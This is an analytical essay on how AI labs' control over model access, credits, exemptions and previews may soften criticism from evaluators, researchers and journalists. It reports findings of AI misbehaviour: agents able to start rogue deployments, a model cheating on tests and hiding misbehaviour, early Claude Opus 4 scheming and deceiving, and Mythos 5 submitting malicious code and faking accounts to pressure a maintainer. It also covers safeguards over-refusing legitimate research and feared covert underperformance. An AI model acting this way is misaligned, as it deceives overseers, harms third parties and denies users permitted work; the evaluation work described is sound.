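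A discussion under the forum post about whether METR could say publicly if it had a version of Fable without the restrictions on AI research gives some idea of how this dependence can feel. One commenter thought METR had a good reason to keep quiet, because other groups would start asking for the same access. This commenter wanted outside access to be "as cheap and riskless as possible for the labs" while outsiders depended on the labs' goodwill. Another was confused that safety researchers were making the labs' arguments for them. The exchange doesn't show that METR withheld anything, and it concerned the terms of access rather than a finding about a model. But the first commenter openly recommended silence to protect access, which would be softening if an evaluator did it.

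### Safeguards that block legitimate research

The forum post's author wrote that safeguards weren't yet a problem because they had seen no outside safety researchers complain about them. Several then complained in the comments. One said that cyber safeguards had become a "huge issue" for their team's work on control, methods for keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it can't be trusted. A researcher at Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, said Fable blocked their work "reasonably often", although they were only reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. A third found that Fable refused anything about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, even for toy models. They suspected that Anthropic was protecting itself from competitors.

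Others couldn't reproduce the problem. One had used about two million tokens on similar research without a refusal, and agreed with the pretraining researcher that something earlier in a long conversation might have triggered the refusals. Another got a refusal only when the model wrote about networks that imitate biological neurons, which suggested that the biology safeguards were the cause. These anecdotes show that researchers can't tell why a refusal happened, but they come from a few people who chose to comment, so they don't establish how often refusals occur. The pretraining researcher had stopped using Fable for such work, partly out of fear that it would secretly give worse answers instead of refusing.

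Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. Its head of product management for research told Axios at Fable's launch that the company was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate security work would go to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says Fable models will keep blocking professional biology and drug development for now, while the company works with the US government on a separate access programme.

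Safeguards of this kind treat critics and admirers alike, so on their own they give nobody a reason to soften criticism. Exemptions can, because somebody has to decide who gets one. Security researchers can apply for them under published rules. A commenter knew of no similar programme for research on AI itself. Without one, people in that field have to negotiate privately with the lab they are studying.

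### The labs' programmes for outside researchers

OpenAI's main programme for people who study its models, the Researcher Access Program, gives up to $1,000 in credits for work on subjects such as alignment, fairness and misuse. The credits cover only publicly available models, expire after a year and can't be transferred if a researcher changes university. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, staff review applications every three months to check that they fit the programme's priorities and that the applicant is genuine.

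Under its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on weaknesses in its models and doesn't require recipients to clear papers before publishing, though it asks them to report security problems immediately. The grounds for losing access are less clear. The programme invites proposals on misuse and on how models behave under attack, but this work can closely resemble the unsolicited safety testing that the 2025 usage policies prohibit. An accepted application might count as an invitation, but a researcher without one has less protection. Under its *Service credit terms*, OpenAI can cancel credits when it suspends an account, and the researcher's remedy is to appeal to OpenAI.

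Anthropic has a similar programme that gives free credits for safety and alignment research. As of May 2025, Anthropic did not provide unreleased models through it.

Both companies are more generous to scientists who use their models as tools. In July 2026 OpenAI promised free access for 100,000 researchers, starting with 10,000, as part of a $250 million initiative (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026)). Since 23 November, each researcher it accepts through the standard application has received three subscriptions for up to a year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits the programme to natural sciences, engineering, mathematics and computer science, so a political scientist studying OpenAI's influence would not qualify. Anthropic is offering 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions for a year, and up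 to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science programme.

Under the AI for Science rules, which Anthropic updated in August 2026, the company chooses recipients at its sole discretion and can cancel the programme at any time. Recipients must take part in surveys and interviews. They also let Anthropic use their names and photographs in advertising forever, without payment, so a recipient who later criticised the company could still appear in its promotional material. The rules give Anthropic no right to approve what recipients publish.

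None of these terms makes criticism a reason for refusal or withdrawal. But most of the grants last no more than a year, so a researcher who wants more has to apply again, and by then the lab can read what the researcher has published. A reporter who has to keep going back to the same source is in a similar position, though many of the researchers have little at stake. A university could replace $1,000 in credits fairly easily. Losing $50,000 would hurt more, but most of the scientists who receive that much study subjects such as proteins or prime numbers and have little to say about the company.

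## Independent evaluators who rely on AI labs for access

Third-party evaluators have much more at stake, because they publish judgements on the labs that supply them with unreleased models. METR described the difficulties of this position in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*.

METR investigated whether AI agents working inside the leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very robust against security and monitoring.

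### How the assessment worked

The exercise was a pilot with no established template. It went as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, its own use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of its progress.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
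3. Each company chose which of its non-public facts METR could publish. It could remove the others or make them anonymous.
4. METR wrote a public report on the industry as a whole.
5. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. They could comment but had no right to approve it. METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

Until a company had approved some of its non-public information for publication, it could also leave without the public learning that it had taken part. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings and then left.

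METR decided what to conclude, but the companies controlled which facts it could publish. Removing evidence makes a conclusion less convincing even if its wording stays the same. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Companies also removed some interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not mark those omissions. The public therefore probably read a somewhat weaker case than METR could have made.

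### What METR left out

METR's need for good relationships with companies affected how hard it resisted redactions, and METR gives the silent exit as another example of this influence. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

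A careful evaluator would leave out a weak, marginal claim whether it flattered or criticized a company. If METR kept a weakly supported compliment but cut an equally weak criticism, the report would lean toward the companies even if every sentence in it were true. Readers can't check for this because they see only the claims that stayed in.

The threshold formula predicts omissions of this kind. METR has no substitute for access, so V is large and a minor criticism is hardly worth any risk of losing access. Evidence of an approaching catastrophe would be worth the risk. An evaluator who gave way to this pressure would therefore drop small criticisms first and keep the large ones. That is fairly reassuring about METR's main conclusion, but less so about the impression readers form of each company from the details.

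Avoiding comparisons helps the company with the worst practices and denies credit to the one with the best. It may also have helped persuade four competitors to take part at once, since no company would want to be ranked last.

METR still stands by its claims and conclusions. It calls the pilot an excellent step toward an assessment that others could repeat, and wants future pilots to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. One reader of the online summary objected that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

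That was probably true in early 2026, when no company had to take part. But a company also benefits from an outside assessment if people believe the assessor. This is Eraslan and Özertürk's credibility condition applied to evaluators, and it gives METR some bargaining power. If a lab forced METR to publish only praise, the praise would soon be worthless, at least if people learned of the arrangement. METR's footnote about its own compromises makes it more likely that they would.

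### Approval before and after the pilot

The pilot gave METR more freedom to publish than several of its other arrangements with labs, both earlier and later.

| Work | What the lab supplied | The lab's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Early access to models | METR had no right to disclose its findings |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model and sensitive information | OpenAI had to approve the report |
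| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | The model and sensitive information | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Review of an Anthropic risk report, May 2026 | Unpublished evidence | Anthropic could redact or veto the review |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | The best internal models and unpublished evidence | Companies could withhold facts or leave, but not block the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, a version without safeguards and raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the report |

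In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It called its work on them informal pilots or research collaborations, done under NDA and without the access a proper evaluation needed. OpenAI had not given it the final version of GPT-4 or let it fine-tune the model.

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its GPT-5 evaluation in August 2025, and noted that no other report on its website had needed a company's approval. By then OpenAI was giving METR more sensitive information and wanted to check what it published. In the pilot, four companies shared a great deal of such material and settled for control over their own facts, which shows that labs don't always need to control the whole text in return for sharing it. But these terms didn't become the rule. A month later, METR again needed OpenAI's approval, for the report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

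An appendix to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why Anthropic had a veto over the review. The two organisations' non-disclosure agreement required Anthropic to check the text, mainly so that it could redact sensitive information, and METR could have told readers about any redactions. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also block the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions and did not block the review. METR wants future agreements to limit Anthropic to redactions.

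Besides approving a report, a lab can influence it by supplying information that the evaluator doesn't verify. For the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, OpenAI assured METR, among other things, that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities and that OpenAI knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. METR summarised these statements in a table, said it had not independently verified them, and assumed they were true. This is the kind of source dependence Gans found in newsrooms. The table at least shows which parts of the assessment would fail if OpenAI were mistaken.

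### What METR's employees may say about labs

METR also restricts what its own employees say. Its confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels and covers unreleased models, relationships with labs, policy work and funding. According to excerpts that METR published in February 2026, employees should comment on labs using only public information, and make that clear. They may point out that a lab's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that one lab's model outperformed another's in METR's tests. Except in official communications, they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no lab has anything close to a given capability. New employees practise with live mock questioning.

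The policy is sensible, because an employee who has confidentially tested the next generation of models would reveal something about them by saying that no lab can yet do a task. It covers praise as well as criticism, so it doesn't in itself favour labs. But it means that some of the best-informed outsiders have to stay vague in public arguments about what labs are building.

METR lists "confirming we don't have access to something" as an easy way to let confidential information slip. If employees confirmed this every time METR lacked access to a model, people could infer from a refusal to answer that METR had it.

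### The argument over disclosing a lack of access

This reasoning is weaker in a case discussed in the forum thread under *Model access for third-parties*. Anthropic had already released Fable, and it was public knowledge that the model's safeguards could block research on AI development. A METR employee wrote that always having to work under those safeguards would be "pretty bad" for METR's ability to measure such research. But as far as the employee knew, METR had said nothing publicly about its level of access, except for models whose evaluations it had published. Someone asked whether METR could complain in public if a lab refused it access it needed.

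The employee thought that it could at some point, but was guessing, because their job was to develop test methods rather than run evaluations. METR usually describes its access in the evaluation report. If a model were still secret, the employee expected METR to wait for its release and meanwhile complain to the lab about any regulations the lab was breaking. They expected METR to also tell the government if the missing access meant that it couldn't rule out an imminent catastrophe. The employee added that METR is not very adversarial with labs day to day, and has options it doesn't use or hasn't asked for.

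Those who favoured silence worried that an evaluator known to have special access would become a target for hackers and spies, and would get requests from other groups. The worry about hackers is realistic. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

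Critics replied that a lab loses almost nothing by ignoring extra requests. One thought it "clearly very bad" if evaluators had barred themselves from raising the issue. The critics were more sympathetic to secrecy about models tested for cyber or biological risks. One commenter noted that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators are supposed to get versions of models with minimal safeguards. If a lab didn't provide these, an evaluator's silence would help hide that.

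For a model already on sale, the critics have the better argument, because a hacker wants to know who has special access and learns little from hearing who lacks it. People could still work out who has access by exclusion, as METR worries, because if an evaluator announces every refusal, its silence suggests that it was given access. Stating the level of access in every evaluation report would avoid that problem, though the information may come too late for anyone to act on it.

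Silence also makes it harder for evaluators to act together the way news organisations did when they refused the Pentagon's public rules. Evaluators who keep their terms to themselves can't tell whether a lab has refused everyone or only them, and each has to decide alone whether to complain.

### Free tokens and paid evaluations

METR and Apollo Research, an evaluator best known for testing whether models deceive people, have opposite rules about money.

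METR gets most of its funding from donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from frontier lab employees or at their direction. It does use "significant free tokens" from the companies, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably pay for much of its ordinary use of public models if the free tokens stopped. But it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or a company's internal records. Refusing payment therefore removes one source of influence, but the companies still control this access, which is a more important one.

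Apollo charges. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger and older industries, and says it generally asks for market rates. It then sets limits:

- It takes no work where the fee depends on the result.
- Outside those contracts, it accepts no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
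- Anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

The first rule stops a lab from paying more for a good result, but the lab can still hire someone else next time. An Apollo evaluator who angers a client therefore risks losing the next fee as well as access to the next model. In the threshold formula, V is larger by the amount of that fee. METR avoids the risk of losing a fee.

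On the other hand, a fee for agreed work is easier to judge than a gift, because readers can ask what the lab paid and what it got. A large supply of free tokens for general research has no such terms, and Apollo's second rule might exclude it if tokens count as a grant. Comparing the two organisations' findings wouldn't show which policy works better, because they mostly test for different things. A fairer comparison would be between paid and unpaid teams running the same tests on the same model.

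### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. Many of the mathematicians who contributed didn't know that OpenAI was paying for it.

OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of the FrontierMath benchmark. It owns them and has the solutions to most of them, as Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the benchmark's November announcement, but OpenAI gave permission only before it launched its o3 model in December. At that launch, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model. Epoch then announced the partnership but didn't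 explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see solutions.

The contract only partly explains Epoch AI's silence. It allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, which Epoch admits it should have done more systematically. Epoch could also have delayed the November announcement until it had permission to name the sponsor.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information from the start. It also began contacting contributors individually. To check scores independently, it was preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

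If a model did much better on the other problems than on those 50, that would suggest it had benefited from the solutions OpenAI held. The check can detect only a large advantage, because if a model's true success rate is 25%, chance alone will typically move its score on 50 problems by about six percentage points in either direction.

The case is mainly about funding and ownership, and Epoch remained free to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. But the contract withheld the information people needed to judge those results. Someone who read about o3's score that December could not have known that OpenAI had most of the answers, and so had no reason to discount the score.

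### Damaging findings by evaluators with access

Evaluators who depend on labs have still published a good deal that the labs must have disliked. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a strong example, because Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the most sceptical answer employees could choose was that the chance was below 50%. An employee who thought it almost impossible would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with the five people whose first answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic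 had pressed them hard, but people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

After the follow-up, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) considered this a significant problem and wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of such automation.

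METR published two versions of the review. One assessed the report as Anthropic had written it, and the other accounted for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix lists the two issues METR dropped from the second version, so readers can see what the company's response changed.

METR kept its access after this criticism. According to METR's list of its own work, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September 2026, and in October and November it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report. So q seems to have been low for criticism of this kind. But METR had agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, and a lab might react differently to an evaluator who found its next product too dangerous to sell.

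Apollo came close to that in 2025. After testing an early version of Claude Opus 4, it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally, because the model schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published the advice in its own system card, the document a lab releases about a new model. That counts against the idea that labs tolerate only mild criticism. But the advice was easier to publish because it concerned a version Anthropic wasn't going to sell and a fault Anthropic said it had fixed.

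OpenAI likewise approved METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR wrote that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in the model than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR also mentioned incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. It found these somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch and report such behaviour, it would probably catch worse tendencies too. A sceptic might call that reading generous, but METR also reached a conclusion that a lab would not choose. It said that a future model with fewer visible faults could worry it more, because the model might have learned to hide them.

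The most damaging case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government. In July 2026 AISI found that AI agents it was testing on a hacking exercise had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. These occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

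In the worst of these, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls this a serious incident, though it caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Models from other providers behaved similarly.

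UK AISI published these findings about Anthropic, whose models it needs, which is evidence of its independence. But it would have had trouble keeping the incident quiet, because it had to tell GitHub, where the agent had acted, and the users the agent had contacted. AISI also acknowledged that its own test design was partly to blame, so the incident embarrassed AISI as well as Anthropic. And AISI doesn't depend on labs for its budget. The case is therefore weaker evidence that a small nonprofit would publish a finding known only to it and the lab.

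### Findings that never appear

All these examples come from work that reached the public, often with the lab's consent. They show that labs sometimes allow severe criticism, but they can't show how often evaluators withheld criticism.

Silent exit makes this worse because it can remove a whole company from the results. Suppose six companies join an assessment and the evaluator finds serious problems at two. If one of those two leaves silently, readers see serious problems at one company in five (20%) instead of two in six (33%), even though the evaluator has written nothing false.

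METR lists Amazon among its partners in piloting risk assessments, and xAI has given METR access and tokens, but neither company was among the four participants in the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR may never have asked them, or they may have declined. Because of the silent exit rule, outsiders also can't rule out that they joined and then withdrew. The same would be true of any other company missing from the list.

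Evaluators miss some findings because they don't have enough time. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, AISI had seven days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator with three days may honestly report that it found nothing alarming. A lab that grants so little time may just be in a hurry, but it still gets a milder report, even though nobody softened the findings.

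Published reports would be more informative if readers knew in advance what an evaluator meant to test. The METR employee in the forum discussion mentioned that METR could insist on publishing its methods beforehand. Readers could then notice a missing result, as they can when a scientist registers an experiment and reports only part of it. This wouldn't help them notice missing discoveries that nobody had planned for, such as an unflattering fact in a company's internal records. To catch those omissions, someone would have to compare METR's private reports with the public one and check whether the claims METR dropped were weaker than the ones it kept.

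## Journalists, reviewers and commentators who cover AI labs

Unlike METR, a reporter who loses a lab's cooperation can keep working, because employees and former employees may still talk. Karen Hao, who has reported on OpenAI since 2019, kept reporting this way after losing the company's cooperation.

Karen Hao spent three days inside OpenAI for MIT Technology Review, which published her profile of the company in 2020. She wrote that OpenAI claimed to be open and collaborative but was highly secretive and competitive. It also denied having commercial aims, although it had just received $1 billion from Microsoft. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she said that the company was deeply unhappy with the profile and refused to talk to her for three years.

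OpenAI relented when Hao began a book. Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025) reproduces a Mashable interview in which she describes the negotiations. She warned OpenAI that she would be critical and promised it every chance to challenge her criticisms. It agreed to cooperate, and they discussed terms for almost six months. During that time she hesitated to contact employees herself, and she began to wonder whether OpenAI was holding out interviews "as a carrot" to limit how many people she approached. When time ran short, she emailed employees directly, and OpenAI withdrew. She suspects that the emails annoyed the company, which by then had other books to choose from.

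Hao had already shown that she would publish criticism and accept the consequences. Even so, the prospect of interviews led her to report less for several months. OpenAI may not have intended this, since slow negotiations with a press office would have the same effect. Nothing suggests that the delay made her book less critical, but a reporter with an earlier deadline might have run out of time before approaching sources without the press office.

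Hao thinks the refusal improved the book by making her report more aggressively, though it also made it harder to represent the company's views accurately. Shortly before publication, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books about it, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance, and complained of people intent on "twisting things". Hao told Big Think that the post drew a lot of attention to her book. In the threshold formula, a public attack like this raises B, what a reporter gains by publishing. A company that stops returning a critic's calls does her the same harm without giving her any publicity.

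### Two books about Sam Altman

Hagey's *The Optimist* and Hao's *Empire of AI* both came out on 20 May 2025. According to The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, had access to Altman, his family, his friends and many of the other main characters. The book's page on the website of its publisher, W. W. Norton, quotes a New York Times review that describes *The Optimist* as written with Altman's cooperation.

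Hao had some access to OpenAI's world even without the company's help. She interviewed more than 260 people who worked for the company or were close to it, and Penguin Random House advertises her as an insider with "intimate access to the world of Sam Altman's OpenAI".

Hagey and Hao largely agree about what happened. Transformer's *Book Review* found that Hao confirmed virtually everything in Hagey's book and often added to it. Both writers report that colleagues at Loopt, Altman's first company, tried to have him removed as chief executive. Both also describe how OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, after the board and his senior executives had stopped trusting what he told them. Most people had assumed that the independent board members initiated the dismissal, but Hagey reported that two of those executives, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, did. She published very damaging material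 about Altman even though he had cooperated with her.

Hagey and Hao differ more in how they judge Altman. The Economist noted that Hagey puts some of his conduct down to a dislike of conflict, while Hao accuses OpenAI of betraying its mission. Transformer thought Hagey was "sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word". Its example was the scandal over agreements that kept departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. Hao treated that scandal as another case of Altman lying.

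That is what mild softening might look like, with the facts intact and the subject's explanation placed where it helps him most. Transformer still preferred Hagey's book. It found many of Hao's arguments about AI flimsy and complained that she repeated the views of the industry's critics without questioning them. The Economist also thought she went too far in comparing AI labs to colonial empires. Reporters whom a company shuts out can come to depend on its opponents, who are easier to reach and glad to help.

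OpenAI knew Hao's work when it decided not to cooperate with her, so she and Hagey probably saw the company differently before either had any interviews. Hagey also set out to write a biography, while Hao first planned a book about the whole industry in which OpenAI would play a smaller part. Hagey may have sincerely concluded that Altman avoids conflict, or she may have warmed to him after hours with his family, and neither would involve fear of losing access.

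Even the books' agreement on facts is hard to interpret. The board crisis gave many people a reason to talk, so Altman could not have kept the story quiet by refusing interviews. Access might matter much more for a story that only he and a few loyal colleagues knew. The books are also only one pair, and Xu needed 651 pairs of articles to estimate the effect of reporters' ties to companies.

### Early access to new models

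Reviewers who test a model before its release depend on the lab in a different way from Hao, since former employees can't supply the model. But they can get it another way on launch day, so early access mainly gives them time and the audience that comes to whoever publishes first.

Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, described how this worked for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025:

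1. A couple of weeks before the launch, OpenAI invited him and four other developers to a "preview event" at its headquarters. He had to guess what they would be previewing.
2. He signed an NDA and a waiver that let OpenAI use video of him.
3. OpenAI paid the developers to try the model for a couple of hours while a professional crew filmed them.
4. Willison used the model for his everyday work until the launch.
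5. On launch day he published his review, and OpenAI's video went up on YouTube.

The five developers did not all agree about GPT-5. Willison called it his new favourite model and said it rarely made mistakes, but he didn't consider it a dramatic departure from earlier models. Two of the others, Shawn Wang and Ben Hylak, were far more excited. Writing as swyx and ben in *GPT-5 Hands-On*, they called it a significant leap towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. The economist Tyler Cowen, who also had early access, published a short, enthusiastic review, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-5s Are Alive*.

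Many ordinary users hated the launch. OpenAI had removed its older models from ChatGPT without warning, including GPT-4o, which some people had grown attached to. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how a Reddit forum filled with complaints almost immediately. Within days, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back.

The early reviewers could have been honest and still missed this. OpenAI had invited developers, who naturally tried the model on programming, and nobody testing a new model in an office can see how people will react when the old one disappears. Their position was much like that of the reporter with the artillery battery. A lab can therefore influence its early reviews by choosing the reviewers, without asking any of them for a favour.

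One of the five, the YouTuber Theo Browne, revised his verdict. He had loved GPT-5 before the launch, and some people who disagreed called him a shill. Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson* describes the video he made in response, in which he said the released GPT-5 was not the model he had tested. His claim has some support, because the released version relied on a router, a component that decides which model answers each question, and thezvi reported that it was broken at first. Users may well have been getting worse answers than Browne had.

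Birchtree's author wasn't convinced this was the whole explanation. Browne denied that taking part in the launch had affected his opinion, but the author thought that anyone who already liked a model would like it more after early access and an appearance in the company's marketing. He included himself, recalling that he had once been much more excited recording a podcast at a conference than he would have been on an ordinary call.

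If he is right, the cause was excitement rather than fear, and a promise of future invitations would not have changed Browne's first review. A fairly easy test could separate these two explanations from the router problem. Early reviewers and newcomers could both rate the released version without knowing each other's scores. If the early group still rated it higher, a difference between versions couldn't be the reason. The lab would also have to choose the early group at random, because otherwise it might have invited the people most likely to enjoy the model.

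Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, said on launch day that launch day is the worst time to review a model, because reviewers know so little about it. That is also an argument for early access. Willison had two weeks with GPT-5 before he gave an opinion, while a reviewer without an invitation had to either publish after a few hours of testing or publish late.

Readers also have more protection here than with political news. Once a lab releases a model, anyone with an account can compare it with the reviews, and Browne was in trouble within about a week. A reviewer who regularly oversold new models would therefore soon lose the trust that makes his praise useful to a lab.

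That protection is weaker when the public can't use the model for long. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes a newsletter about AI, had access to Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. He disclosed this at the start of his launch-day review, *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (Mollick, 2026), and called the model "a very real leap over every model I have used before". He also said he had tested everything except cybersecurity, which the safeguards blocked, although most of the discussion had been about security. Anthropic took the model offline within days to comply with the government's directive, so for a while readers had to rely on Mollick and the few others who had used it. If only selected partners ever receive a model, as with Mythos Preview, the public might never find out that an early user had exaggerated.

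### Disclosing gifts and other interests

Willison has explained in unusual detail how he handles the conflict. In June 2025 he added a disclosures section to his site's "about" page, listing his sources of income and the companies that have supported his work. He takes no payment for writing about particular topics because, he says, his credibility is one of his most valuable assets. That reason fits Eraslan and Özertürk's model.

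He also discloses smaller benefits in the posts they relate to. Under the tag "disclosures", Willison has collected the following, among others:

| Company | What he received | What he wrote |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Two weeks with GPT-5 and payment for the filmed session | His new favourite model, though no dramatic departure |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | A preview of a coding tool, with a flight, hotel and some dinners | A competent entry that lacked some useful features |
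| Nvidia, October 2025 | A preview unit of a desktop AI computer | Great hardware, but early days for the software around it |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | A weekend with a new coding agent | Very promising results |
| GitHub, October 2026 | A free conference ticket | A report on GitHub's figures |

Nvidia set an embargo date but paid the writer no cash and did not ask for a say in what he wrote. He said he would have refused such a request. He told readers they could consider the post his first sponsored one if they liked.

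OpenAI's payment to Willison is a harder case. It was for the filmed session, not his review, so it was consistent with his rule. But the review and the video covered the same model and came out on the same day, so a reader could reasonably treat the payment as relevant to both. Because Willison mentioned the payment, readers could decide for themselves whether it was.

His verdicts are mostly favourable but rarely glowing, and several contain criticism. This is mild evidence that he doesn't trade praise for invitations, though a reviewer who took care to limit his criticism could have the same record. Companies kept inviting him despite this modest criticism.

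Reviewers can disclose only their own dealings with a lab. If a lab quietly stopped inviting its harshest reviewers, every remaining review could carry a complete and honest disclosure, and the reviews as a group would still favour the lab. The excluded reviewers would be best placed to reveal this, but they would have trouble proving it, because a lab that invites only five developers to an event leaves out nearly everyone for ordinary reasons.

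Some writers and outlets have interests opposed to a lab's. Newton opens his column on the GPT-5 backlash by saying that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Mashable ended its interview with Hao by noting that its parent company, Ziff Davis, had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement the month before. Neither interest involves access, but either could encourage criticism of OpenAI, so it would be a mistake to credit every critical article to reporters' independence.

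### Interviews and events

Podcast hosts and newsletter writers who publish interviews need the guest more than a reporter needs any one source, because without the guest they have no interview. OpenAI's executives are valuable guests. On the day GPT-5 came out, the technology talk show TBPN broadcast for more than four hours with 17 speakers, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Mark Chen (Coogan, *OpenAI LIVE*, 2025). *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* was Altman's second appearance in Stratechery, a newsletter about the business of technology.

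The Stratechery interview begins with a question about where Altman grew up. The interviewer explained that he normally asks first-time guests about their background and had missed the chance when Altman appeared jointly with someone else. A critic of access journalism might call the opening soft, but it would be unfair to the interviewer to judge the interview by its gentlest question.

A published interview lets the audience judge the questions. Someone who knows the subject can notice that the host let an evasive answer pass or never asked about a lawsuit or a safety failure. The audience can't tell whether the host agreed beforehand to leave a topic out, or which guests refused to come on because of what the host had said about them. Off-the-record briefings are even harder to judge, since readers don't see the questions or the answers and may not know that a briefing took place.

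Company events fall somewhere in between. Willison told his readers what Microsoft gave him at its event in Seattle, including meals and a preview of its coding tool. The preview probably mattered more than the meals, because he could get it only from Microsoft.

### Labs' own channels

Labs now depend less on journalists, reviewers and commentators to reach the public. OpenAI presented GPT-5 on its own livestream, and Altman used X to announce the return of GPT-4o and to steer readers away from Hao's book. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, more people than any newspaper reaches.

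Steve Dowling (2026), in *Media scrutiny matters*, argued that companies have taken this too far. He led communications at Apple and was the first person OpenAI hired for that role. He described company-owned podcasts as a favourite place to make news, which he found understandable because they feel safe. He also complained that too many executives attack reporters when they do face them. He argued that "We need the press more than they need us", because people give more weight to a company's answers when someone has asked hard questions.

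Dowling has spent his career persuading executives to talk to reporters, so he has reason to think it worthwhile. But his argument also follows from the credibility condition. A lab can tell hundreds of millions of people that its new model is excellent, but they will discount the claim because it comes from the lab. OpenAI's film of the five developers was a way around this problem because it put outsiders' reactions on the company's own channel, where OpenAI rather than an outside editor could choose which ones to show.

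Direct channels should weaken a reporter's bargaining position, because a lab that can reach the public without her loses less by cutting her off. In the threshold formula, this raises q, the chance that she loses access if she criticizes the lab. With V still at 10 and δ at 0.9, increasing q from 0.1 to 0.3 would raise the threshold from 9 to 27, and she would hold back many more stories.

But direct channels can also make access less valuable. If a lab announces everything to everyone at once, a reporter with good contacts gets fewer exclusives. Suppose that halves V to 5. The threshold is then 13.5, not much higher than it was originally. Which effect is larger probably depends on what the lab still keeps for private conversations.

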